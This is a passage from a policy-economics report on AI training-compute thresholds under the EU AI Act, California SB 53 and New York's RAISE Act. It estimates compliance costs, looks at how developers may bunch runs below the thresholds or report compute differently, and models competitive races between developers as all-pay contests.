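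An independent figure is close to this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a $41 million training cost for OpenAI's GPT-4, from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so its training cost about $19.5 million per 10^25 FLOP.

Developing a model costs far more than the final run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that chips and staff were the largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Energy was 2 to 6 percent of the total. They estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of GPT-4 at €457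 million. The figure is high mostly because it includes the full purchase price of the chips and the equipment around them, which can be reused to train other models.

The smaller figure is the right one for the decision at the threshold, because a developer that trims its run to 10^25 FLOP saves some chip time but still pays its researchers and owns its data center. Even a company that owns its chips can use the rental price, since that is roughly what someone else would pay for the freed hours.

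### What the duties cost in Europe

There seems to be no official cost estimate for the European duties that begin at 10^25. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment covered the rules for high-risk AI systems, and the proposal had no compute threshold at the time. A dispute over what that assessment counted is also relevant here. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission left out the cost of a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for staying within the rules. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff thought that including it would be "misleading" because most of the companies already had one. Ben Mueller included it in his higher estimate for the Center for Data Innovation.

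The Commission's approach to F is right in principle. If a developer would test its model for dangerous abilities anyway, the law adds only the cost of doing so in the required form. But this makes F different for every company, because a developer with an established safety team may need a few weeks of extra work, while a newcomer may have to build the team.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for these models, made the most detailed estimate in December 2023. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, it allowed:

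- €483,000 for internal evaluations, by five extra staff working for four months on San Francisco salaries;
- €138,000 for outside evaluators at $3,000 per expert per day, with an even chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

That is about €980,000, or $1.1 million at the exchange rate the memo used. At 10^26 the total rises to only €1.4 million. The Future Society called these costs negligible because they came to 0.42 percent and 0.07 percent of its figures for total investment. But at the European line, $1.1 million is more than 5 percent of the rental price of the run. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one with the rental price bears on whether to stop at the line.

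The estimate is too high in some ways and too low in others. It was based on the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the Act that passed. Under the final Act, most providers must keep technical documentation even if their models are well below 10^25, so much of the €360,000 is not a cost of crossing. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that the code of practice's transparency and copyright chapters also cover the duties of all providers, so only the safety and security chapter counts toward F. Dropping the whole €360,000 would lower the total to about €620,000. But The Future Society didn't include the cost of cybersecurity, which could be expensive for a company that has never had to protect a model from professional thieves. It also assumed that every developer already had a team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses. A middle value of $1 million seems fair.

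### What the duties cost in America

The August fiscal analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) gives costs for the government but not for developers. It reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. Those figures are for a version of the bill that still included audits, but they give some idea of what New York's new office might charge. If that office also cost $2 million a year and five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

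The only official estimate of a developer's own burden comes from the Commerce Department, for a rule it proposed under President Biden's executive order but never put into effect. The department expected quarterly reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, which Will Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) converts to 333 hours each. At $230 an hour, about the rate for the best-paid evaluator in The Future Society's estimate, that is $77,000 a year. Three industry groups told the department its figure was much too low. The chief executive of a crypto payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though nothing indicates that the firm had experience with large training runs.

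Official estimates of paperwork are often poor. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart instead asked chatbots, which estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $230 an hour, the first year would cost between $246,000 and $646,000. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and these were for a June 2025 draft that required audits, a requirement New York later dropped. But Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the high end may be close for a company that has to comply in all three states. Adding the hypothetical $400,000 for New York's office to that high end brings F to roughly $1 million.

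### The second run is cheaper

Much of this spending happens once per company. The Future Society estimates that the quality management system accounts for about €330,000, and a developer can reuse it for its next model. The developer has to repeat the evaluations, although it can probably reuse some of the tests. F for a second European model might therefore be about $700,000, compared with $1.1 million for the first. If K is $20 million, the affected range would then extend to 28 percent above the line instead of about a third.

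A second run over the threshold adds even less in America, where one safety framework covers the whole company. Under SB 53, one anonymous channel for whistleblowers also covers the whole company, and a large developer must update them every month on any investigation. The main addition is a transparency report, which a developer can include in its system card or model card, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Many companies already publish one of these documents with a new model, so the second run costs them hardly anything.

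The three states' laws also overlap, so a developer that complies with one has already done much of the work of complying with the others. A future federal law might not add much work either. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three laws let developers meet some duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard.

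Company-level duties, however, recur. At the high end of Rinehart's range, five years of compliance with the RAISE Act would take 9,210 hours and cost $2.1 million. A developer that would otherwise never cross the threshold should count all of that as part of F. One that expects to cross next year anyway should count only the first year.

### Delay, disclosure and legal risk

Delay may be a larger part of F than staff time. The Future Society expected an outside evaluation to take one to three months. This delays nothing if it happens while the developer is still refining the model, but the loss can be large if the finished model has to wait. Suppose a model that took $20 million of computation will bring in $40 million over a year, after which better models replace it. A month's delay would cost $3.3 million, three times as much as the evaluations and paperwork together.

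No American state makes a developer wait for approval of a model, so delays there should be shorter. Even short delays could be expensive, because the models are worth more. On the same assumptions, a $200 million run would bring in $400 million over a year, and a one-week delay would cost $7.7 million.

Developers may also worry about giving information to rivals. SB 53 limits this risk by letting them black out trade secrets and anything that would weaken their security, as long as they describe what they removed and why. They also send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state in confidence. In Europe, the Commission's public list reveals that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, a fact that is hardly secret for most models.

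Legal exposure differs greatly between the United States and Europe. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is half a percent of K at the American line. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set much larger fines. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they were up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million on a $200 million run. For a European provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. If crossing the line adds a 5 percent chance of that fine, perhaps because the Commission might reject a careless risk assessment, the expected cost is €750,000, almost as much as the cost of the compliance work.

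### Possible gains from being covered

Developers might recover some of F. The Future Society argued that compliance improves a company's reputation and helps it sell to other businesses, but it gave no figure. A bank choosing between two models might well prefer the one whose developer is supervised by the AI Office. If that preference were worth $1 million to the developer, the net cost of crossing would be zero and the developer would have no reason to stay below the threshold. If it were worth more, a developer planning a run slightly below the threshold would want to extend it past the threshold, and models would cluster just above 10^25 instead of just below.

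Any benefit from being covered seems unlikely to matter much, because a developer can get most of it without crossing the threshold. A company with a smaller model can hire outside evaluators and publish the results. Anthropic supported SB 53, which covers it, but that is better evidence that the duties put little burden on Anthropic than that being covered was profitable.

### How much bunching to expect

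Solving x ln x − x + 1 = F/K with these figures gives the largest preferred run that a developer would cut back to the threshold.

| Line | Case | F | F/K | Largest run cut back to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, K = $20 million | Low | $200,000 | 1% | 1.145 × 10^25 |
| | Middle | $1 million | 5% | 1.33 × 10^25 |
| | High | $5 million | 25% | 1.79 × 10^25 |
| 10^26, K = $200 million | Low | $100,000 | 0.05% | 1.03 × 10^26 |
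| | Middle | $1 million | 0.5% | 1.10 × 10^26 |
| | High | $10 million | 5% | 1.33 × 10^26 |

The low cases describe a developer that already tests its models and needs only some extra reporting. The middle cases are the estimates of staff time and fees. The high cases add legal risk and a delay of a month in Europe or a week in America.

The European range is wide enough to matter. Suppose that, without the law, developers' preferred runs between 10^25 and 10^26 would be spread evenly on a log scale, with as many between 1 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 and 4 × 10^25. Developers would then shrink about one in eight of these runs to the threshold in the middle case, and one in four in the high case. At the American threshold, they would shrink only about one in 24 of the runs between 10^26 and 10^27 in the middle case.

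The square root reduces the effect of errors in K. The middle case ends at 1.48 × 10^25 if K at the European line is $10 million, and at 1.27 × 10^25 if it is $30 million. Combining the highest F with the lowest K gives 2.16 × 10^25.

### Cheaper computation makes the same duties heavier

The thresholds are fixed in FLOP, and the price of a FLOP tends to fall as chips improve. By Clark's figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $119 million on the older A100 chip and $69 million on the H100, before the allowance for failures. Better chips do not reduce the hours that lawyers and evaluators spend on a model. If K at the European line dropped from $20 million to $5 million while F stayed at $1 million, F/K would rise from 5 to 20 percent, and the upper end of the affected range would move from 33 to 70 percent above the line.

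This long-term tendency is uneven. At October's rents, an H100 run costs 37 percent more than when Clark did the calculation. Some parts of F may also shrink along with K. The loss from a month's delay depends on what the model is worth, and a model that anyone can train for $5 million will probably not earn $40 million. A fine set as a percentage of compute cost, as in SB 1047, would fall in proportion to K. Staff time and fixed fees are the parts that grow relative to K.

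### Do the duties fall hardest on small developers?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that fixed compliance costs protect large companies from small ones. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made this accusation against Anthropic in 2025. Compliance does take up a larger share of the cost of smaller runs. The Future Society estimates that a European developer pays €1.0 million at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million at 10^26, so ten times the computation raises the compliance cost by only about 44 percent.

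In America, the revenue conditions remove most of this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the first such condition "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish little more than a web page about its model. If this costs $10,000, F is 0.005 percent of K, and the developer would cut back only runs up to 1 percent above the line. In the middle case, a large company would cut back runs up to 10 percent above it. The American laws therefore give small developers less reason to cut back runs than large ones, as long as no affiliate's revenue takes them over the limit.

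Most small AI companies never get near the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the RAISE Act does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses other firms' models or builds products on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act also exempts universities, while SB 53 does not.

The complaint is stronger in Europe, where the systemic-risk duties have no revenue condition. A company with a turnover of €50 million that trains a model slightly above 10^25 has the same duties as Google, and probably has to hire people for work that Google's staff already do. Its maximum fine is €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, while Google's is 3 percent. Clark predicted that the European threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected, including European companies such as Mistral, because many firms can afford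 a $10 million run. These developers have the strongest reason to stop at 10^25.

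## What counts as training compute, and what can a developer change besides the size of the run?

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has to know which operations count toward it. The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers the main training run, but developers also do a lot of computation before and after it. For example, they use existing models to write training data, and they train new models further to solve problems step by step. The more of this work the rules leave out, the easier it is for a developer to stay under the threshold without training any less.

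### What European developers have to count

The EU AI Act's threshold is based on "cumulative" training compute, which the European Commission interprets in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

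A provider generally has to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and post-training, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material that a model has written), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the provider counts the compute used to generate all 100.

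Providers can exclude the compute used for safety tests, experiments run only to inform researchers, and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers. They can also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 0.8 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold even though pre-training alone was 20 percent below it.

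In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1 percent to the compute used. But Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. They also show that the reported total can depend heavily on which operations count as training. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. If the developer had counted only the operations that adjust parameters, the reported figure would have been less than 0.2 percent of the total.

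Compute still counts after a model is released. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of pre-training as part of the same model, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through updates. A developer that stops at the threshold therefore gives up more than in the single-run illustration, because it also forgoes most later training of that model.

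A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for an entirely new model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that passes the limit with such a model takes on the systemic-risk duties itself. The one-third rule is therefore a second notch, although the Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough to reach it.

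### What California leaves open

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), has a much shorter rule. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" they apply to an earlier model. The statute gives no method for estimating compute and no margin of error.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
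|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Silent |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Silent |
| Training auxiliary models | Does not count | Silent |
| Exploratory experiments, safety tests | Does not count | Silent |

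SB 53 also has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company fine-tuning someone else's model counts only its own operations. But the statute does not address that case directly, and a cautious lawyer might read it differently. Until California settles such questions, two developers could do the same work and, in good faith, calculate different totals.

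### Smaller runs and smaller figures

Tax economists distinguish between real and reporting responses. If a shopkeeper whose income is slightly over a tax threshold starts closing early on Fridays, that is a real response, because the shop does less business. If the shopkeeper claims more expenses instead, that is a reporting response, because only the tax return changes.

An AI developer makes a real response when it trains with fewer operations. It makes a reporting response when it does the same work but classifies some of it differently, much as some Chinese firms relabelled other spending as research to qualify for a tax break. Some of these classifications are false statements, while others are reasonable judgments about unclear cases, such as whether a batch of experiments was exploratory or part of the training.

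Only the real response reduces training. A reporting response changes neither the number of operations the chips perform nor the model's capability. The two look identical in a list of reported figures. If ten developers would have trained at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and all now report 9.9 × 10^24, the list has the same spike below the threshold and the same gap above it whether all ten runs shrank or none did. Bunching in reported figures can therefore show that developers respond to the threshold without showing that it has reduced training.

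A developer may also lose less by changing what it reports than by shrinking the run. The more it shrinks the run, the more value it loses, whereas reclassifying computation leaves the model intact. The amount of computation whose status is in doubt limits how much it can reclassify honestly, and the risk of a fine discourages false statements.

Reported figures can also contain honest errors. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. In the middle European case, the range in which developers would cut back ended 33 percent above the threshold, so it is about as wide as this margin.

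### Other routes to a capable model

A developer can also train less and make up for some of the lost capability in other ways. This is a real response because the run shrinks, but it may do little to reduce the capabilities that worry regulators.

Better algorithms and data are one way to do this. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training on high-quality synthetic data, which took only about 2 percent more compute. They caution that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, because with any given method a smaller run generally produces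 a less capable model.

Distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a large one at much lower cost. Somebody must train the large model first, so a developer that distills its own model does not avoid the large run. If it also sells the large model in Europe, it still has the systemic-risk duties for that model.

Developers can also use more computation during inference, when the model answers questions. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or make several attempts and choose the best. In a hypothetical comparison, *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. None of the thresholds count inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the European threshold could miss the real source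 of new capabilities as developers turned to reasoning models.

Inference is an expensive substitute for training when a model has many users, however, because the developer pays for the extra computation in every answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an estimate that inference uses about four times as much compute as training. If training took one unit of compute and inference took four, halving the training run and doubling the computation per answer would save half a unit and add four. The trade makes more sense if few people use the model, or if the developer uses long reasoning only for hard questions.

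### Why cheap substitutes widen the affected range

A developer that stops at the reporting threshold loses whatever the extra compute would have added to the model. If it can replace most of that cheaply, it loses less by stopping, so the same cost of crossing the threshold is enough to deter larger runs.

The earlier estimates assumed that a developer would use 1 percent less compute if the price rose by 1 percent. If better substitutes led it to use 4 percent less, the affected range would end 75 percent above the threshold instead of 33 percent in the middle European case, and 21 percent above instead of 10 percent in the middle American case.

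A substitute has this effect only if it is worth more to a developer that stops at the threshold than to one that crosses it. With the logarithmic value used earlier, a new algorithm that makes every operation twice as useful adds a × ln 2 to a model's value whatever the size of the run. The difference in value between the smaller and larger models stays the same, so the developer's decision doesn't change. Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of spending less on compute. General progress in algorithms is therefore a weaker reason to expect bunching than a technique that helps small models catch up with large ones.

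The threshold could also influence which techniques developers work on. Erben and colleagues worry that it favors methods that save compute and discourages research on methods that use a lot of compute now but might prove useful later.

### Early estimates and designation

The Commission's guidelines limit some of these responses. Before the large pre-training run starts, a provider must estimate its cumulative compute, including planned post-training. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission and report the figure to two significant digits, along with its method. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model. A developer that has recorded its method and assumptions in advance would find it harder to justify a convenient reclassification later.

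The European Commission's main answer to substitutes for training compute is its power to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. A provider that disagrees must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. But the power mostly concerns models that match the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. Leading developers passed 10^25 FLOP years ago, so an ordinary model trained with slightly less compute than that probably faces little risk of designation. The risk is greater for a model that is unusually efficient or has a very large number of users.

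The moving standard also helps developers just above the threshold. When a provider argues that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the best current models. The provider of a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than the provider of one trained with 10^26. The provider must comply with the duties while it waits for a decision, but if it expects to win, crossing the threshold costs it less and it has less reason to stay below.

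### Checking the declared figures

All of this depends on figures that developers calculate themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

The simplest check is to estimate the same run in two ways, from the chips and from the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, but the Commission lets them choose one, so it would have to request the other. In a sample of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider had broken the rules. That test could catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true total, but not one that was 10 percent over the threshold and reported a figure just below it, which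 is the kind of understatement a notch encourages.

Cloud companies could provide a second source, since they record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. These records set an upper limit on the size of a run. They could also help to find runs that a developer had not declared, as could a register of large computing clusters. The rental records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need cooperation from other governments or from the companies themselves.

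Regulators could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. But an honest developer with a better algorithm would look the same as a dishonest one, so a high score can justify questions but does not prove underreporting. Chips that record their own workloads would give stronger evidence, but Erben and colleagues say the technology is not ready.

The AI Office's remaining sources are documents and people. Most providers must keep technical documentation for the office that includes their training compute. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best hope of catching a small reclassification, because an employee can know why the company made it. If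 the Commission finds that a provider failed to notify it, the systemic-risk duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may owe a fine.

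## In a race between developers, does a notch work like a tax or like a cap?

The calculations so far assume that each developer has no rivals. But a large model is valuable partly because it is better than a competitor's, so a developer that stops at the threshold may lose customers to one that crosses it. If a slightly larger training run wins the whole market, a notch of realistic size works like a small tax on everyone who crosses. In that case, it works like a cap only if the market is worth barely more than the cost of a training run at the threshold.

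### A contest in which everyone pays

Economists model this kind of race as an all-pay contest, in which the highest effort wins the prize but even the losers pay for their effort. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay-auction with complete information*, worked out the equilibria and listed research races among the model's uses. The all-pay contest suits training runs because a developer whose model comes second can't recover what it spent on chip time.

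Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize worth $100 million, and whichever spends more on compute wins. Neither can see the other's plans. If one always spent $60 million, its rival could spend slightly more and win every time, so each has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behavior, each is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing to $100 million. A developer that spends $30 million then wins 30 percent of the time, which is worth $30 million on average, so it breaks even. The same is true of any other amount in that range. Each developer spends $50 million on average, so their combined spending averages $100 million, the full value of the prize.

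Each company has to treat its rival's secret plans as uncertain, even though companies don't set budgets at random. Across many such races, the probabilities correspond to shares of training runs.

### Adding a notch

Now suppose there is a line at $40 million and crossing it costs $5 million. The main papers on limits in these contests cover strict caps and gradually rising penalties, but not fixed charges. The solution below applies their method to a notch as an illustration.

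Let V be the prize, t the spending at the line (the same thing as K) and F the crossing cost. G(x) is the chance that the rival spends x or less. As long as F is fairly small, competition still drives each developer's average profit to zero, so any amount it might choose has to win just often enough to cover its cost:

V × G(x) = x, for amounts below the line

V × G(x) = x + F, for amounts above it

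Some developers stop exactly at the line. Call their share s. A developer at the line ties with a rival that also stopped there, and wins half of those ties. If it spends one dollar more, it wins all of them, which is worth an extra V × s/2, but it has to pay F. Both choices must be equally good, so V × s/2 = F, and therefore:

s = 2F/V

The equation for amounts above the line implies that a share (t + F)/V of choices is at or below the line. A share 2F/V is exactly on the line, which leaves (t − F)/V below it. Those choices range from zero to t − F, with none between t − F and t. Choices resume immediately above the line and continue up to V − F. This solution holds when F is less than t and t + F is less than V.

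In the example, 35 percent of runs cost less than $35 million, 10 percent cost exactly $40 million, and 55 percent cost between $40 million and $95 million. Nobody spends $38 million, because a developer that did would win only 35 percent of the time and lose $3 million on average. If it spent $2 million more, it would reach the threshold and break even.

In a race, the gap in training compute is below the threshold, rather than above it as in the one-developer model. This is because a developer that goes just above the threshold beats every rival that stopped at it, while one that stops just below loses to all of them.

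Rivalry also reduces training far above the line, where F made no difference to how much a lone developer trained. Developers in the race have no profits from which to pay F, so each one above the line spends exactly $5 million less on compute than it would have without the rule. Average spending on compute falls from $50 million to $47.25 million. The average compliance cost is 55 percent of $5 million, or $2.75 million, so average total spending is still $50 million. The larger of the two runs, which matters most if the danger comes from the most capable model, falls from an average of $66.7 million to $62.7 million.

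In this sense the notch works like a light tax. If F is $1 million and the run costs $200 million, the developer cuts its compute by half a percent.

### When the notch becomes a cap

Raising F moves more runs to the line until eventually nobody crosses. If F is at least V − t, a developer that crossed would make no profit even if it were certain to win. If the line is low, developers stop crossing at a smaller F. When both stop at the line, each wins half the time. Crossing would make a win certain, which is worth an extra V/2, so neither crosses if F is at least V/2.

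A notch therefore becomes a cap when F is at least the smaller of V/2 and V − t. If the prize V is $100 million and the line t is at $40 million, F must be at least $50 million. If the line is at $80 million, F need only be $20 million.

Beyond that point, the solution matches the one in Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), where lobbyists compete for a political favor under a strict spending limit. If the limit is less than half the prize, two equal rivals both spend exactly the limit. If it is higher, they choose their spending at random. With a limit of $60 million, each would spend that amount 80 percent of the time and less than $20 million the rest of the time. Average spending is still $50 million, so this cap rules out the largest runs without reducing average compute spending. A $5 million notch in the same place would lower the average by $1.75 million.

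A low cap can leave both developers better off. With a cap of $40 million, each spends $40 million for an even chance at $100 million and makes $10 million on average, up from zero without the cap. A notch can produce part of this gain before it becomes a full cap. When F is $45 million, 90 percent of runs are at the line and each developer makes $5 million on average.

This may explain why some companies have asked for common limits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. The paper models two firms advancing a technology that could destroy the industry. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, neither may ever stop, because a firm that stops alone falls behind before its rival responds.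 A charge large enough to act as a cap would remove much of this problem, since each firm would have its own reason to stop at the threshold.

The actual charges are far smaller than that. By the earlier estimates, a run at the European line costs $20 million and crossing adds $1 million, so the notch acts as a cap only if the prize is worth $21 million or less. At the American line, where a run costs about $200 million, the prize would have to be worth $201 million or less.

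### Limits that contestants can exceed

Many spending limits are soft. Kaplan and Wettstein's 2006 comment on Che and Gale, *Caps on Political Lobbying*, gives the example of Ehud Barak's party in Israel, which won the 1999 election and paid a $3.2 million fine for raising $1.2 million illegally. In American baseball and basketball, a team that exceeds the salary cap pays a "luxury tax" in proportion to the excess.

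In Kaplan and Wettstein's model, the cost of a bid rises faster above the limit but never jumps, so the limit is a kink. They found that the limit lowers bids but changes neither total spending nor anyone's chance of winning. Contestants care about how much they pay, and the limit only changes how large a bid each dollar buys, so whoever is willing to pay more still makes the higher bid.

A small notch works much like a tax. Total spending stays at $50 million per developer, but less of it goes to compute. The jump in cost also creates the spike and the gap. No level of compute costs a developer between $40 million and $45 million, so anyone willing to pay an amount in that range ends up at the line. Total spending falls only when F is greater than t.

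### Unequal rivals

Suppose the prize is worth $200 million to a leading developer, perhaps because it already has more customers, and $100 million to a follower. Without a threshold, the follower doesn't compete half the time. On average, the follower spends $25 million and the leader spends $50 million, and the leader wins 75 percent of the time.

| Rule at $40 million | Compute spending by both | Compliance costs | Leader's chance of winning |
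|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | None | 75% |
| Notch of $5 million for both | $70.9 million | $4.1 million | 75% |
| Strict cap | $80 million | None | 50% |

The strict cap increases total compute, which is Che and Gale's best-known result. When the stronger side can't outspend the weaker one, the weaker side has a reason to compete. The notch doesn't have this effect, because the leader can still outspend the follower by paying F. In the example, the leader stops at the threshold 10 percent of the time and the follower 5 percent of the time.

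Economists disagree about how general the paradox is. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, found that when contestants have private information, a cap doesn't raise the average bid if costs grow in proportion to bids or more slowly. A cap can raise it if costs grow faster than bids, as they might for developers whose purchases push up the price of scarce chips. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, attribute the different results to the competition each contestant faces. Two unequal rivals face very different opponents, so a cap can change one side's behavior abruptly. In a large field, everyone faces nearly the same opponents, and the paradox disappears unless costs grow faster than bids. The leading AI companies are few and unequal, so Che and Gale's model probably fits them better.

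A laboratory test gives the paradox only weak support. In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022), 240 participants competed in pairs for a prize worth 180 units to one player and 60 to the other. A bid cap of 29 should have raised a pair's total bids from 40 to 58. The weaker players did bid more, but the stronger ones bid less aggressively, and the total changed much less than predicted. Both types also bid zero surprisingly often.

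### When the rivals pay different charges

The charge can differ between rivals, as it does in America, where large companies have most of the duties. Che and Gale (2006), replying to Kaplan and Wettstein, showed that even a soft limit can raise total spending if it raises the stronger contestant's costs by more than the weaker one's.

In the $200 million example, suppose only the leader pays the $5 million. The follower stays out 47.5 percent of the time instead of 50. In the 2.5 percent of cases that make up the difference, it trains a model just past the line and beats a leader that stopped at the line to avoid the charge. Total compute rises from $75 million to $76 million. A law that exempts small companies could therefore slightly increase training, and the exempt companies' runs would cluster just above the line.

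The opposite can happen when a developer pays F once for all its models. Suppose two rivals have equal $100 million prizes, but one crossed the line with an earlier model and owes nothing more, while the newcomer still has to pay $5 million. The newcomer now stays out of the race 5 percent of the time, and the established developer places 5 percent of its runs just past the line. Neither stops at the line. If both had already crossed, the line would have no effect on their next models.

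### How fragile is the spike?

The spike in the equal race depends on exact ties. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, showed that under a strict cap, changing the rule for ties changes the whole equilibrium. AI customers have no such rule, and if two developers use the same amount of compute, the one with better data or algorithms will probably have the better model.

Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, point out that rivals under the same legal limit can still have different limits on their results, because one may be slightly better at turning spending into success. With a notch, even a tiny advantage of this kind matters if both developers know about it. In the $100 million race, the developer with the advantage stops at the line 5 percent of the time, down from 10 percent. Its rival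 never stops there and places 5 percent of its runs just above the line. The gap below the line closes, and across both developers, 2.5 percent of runs are now at the line and another 2.5 percent are just above it.

Adding equal rivals has a milder effect. If three developers all behave alike, each stops at the line about 8 percent of the time. But this is only one possible equilibrium. Baye and colleagues showed that contests with more than two equal players have many equilibria, including some in which players with identical prospects behave very differently.

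### Prizes for second place

AI markets rarely give everything to one company. Suppose the winner gets $100 million and the loser $40 million. Each developer can count on $40 million, so V is the $60 million difference they are competing for. With the same line and $5 million charge, 58 percent of runs are below the line, 17 percent at it and 25 percent above. The notch has a larger effect because there is less to gain from winning. A third equal rival would undo part of this. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* explains that when there are more equal players than prizes, competition reduces their expected profits to zero.

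Revenue may also depend on compute more smoothly, so that a slightly larger run wins slightly more customers, as in Fudenberg and Koh's main example. Suppose each of two developers gets a share of the prize equal to its share of their combined compute. Without a line, each would spend a quarter of the prize and make a profit. With a line, both can settle at it if the run they would otherwise choose is not too far above it. If F is 5 percent of K, that run can be up to 34 percent above the line, compared with 33 percent for a developer without rivals. If F is half a percent of K, the limit is about 10 percent in both cases.

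The results are then close to those of the one-developer model, and the gap above the threshold reappears. The extent to which rivalry weakens a notch therefore depends more on the value of a small lead than on the number of competitors.

### Compute is only one way to win

A developer can also stop at the threshold and compete by other means, such as better data or more reasoning when the model answers. American political donors who reached the limit on direct contributions could likewise give "soft money" to parties. In discussing that practice, Pastine and Pastine explain that a limit changes neither lobbying costs nor the outcome if donors have another, less efficient way to give and the politician has no preference between policies.

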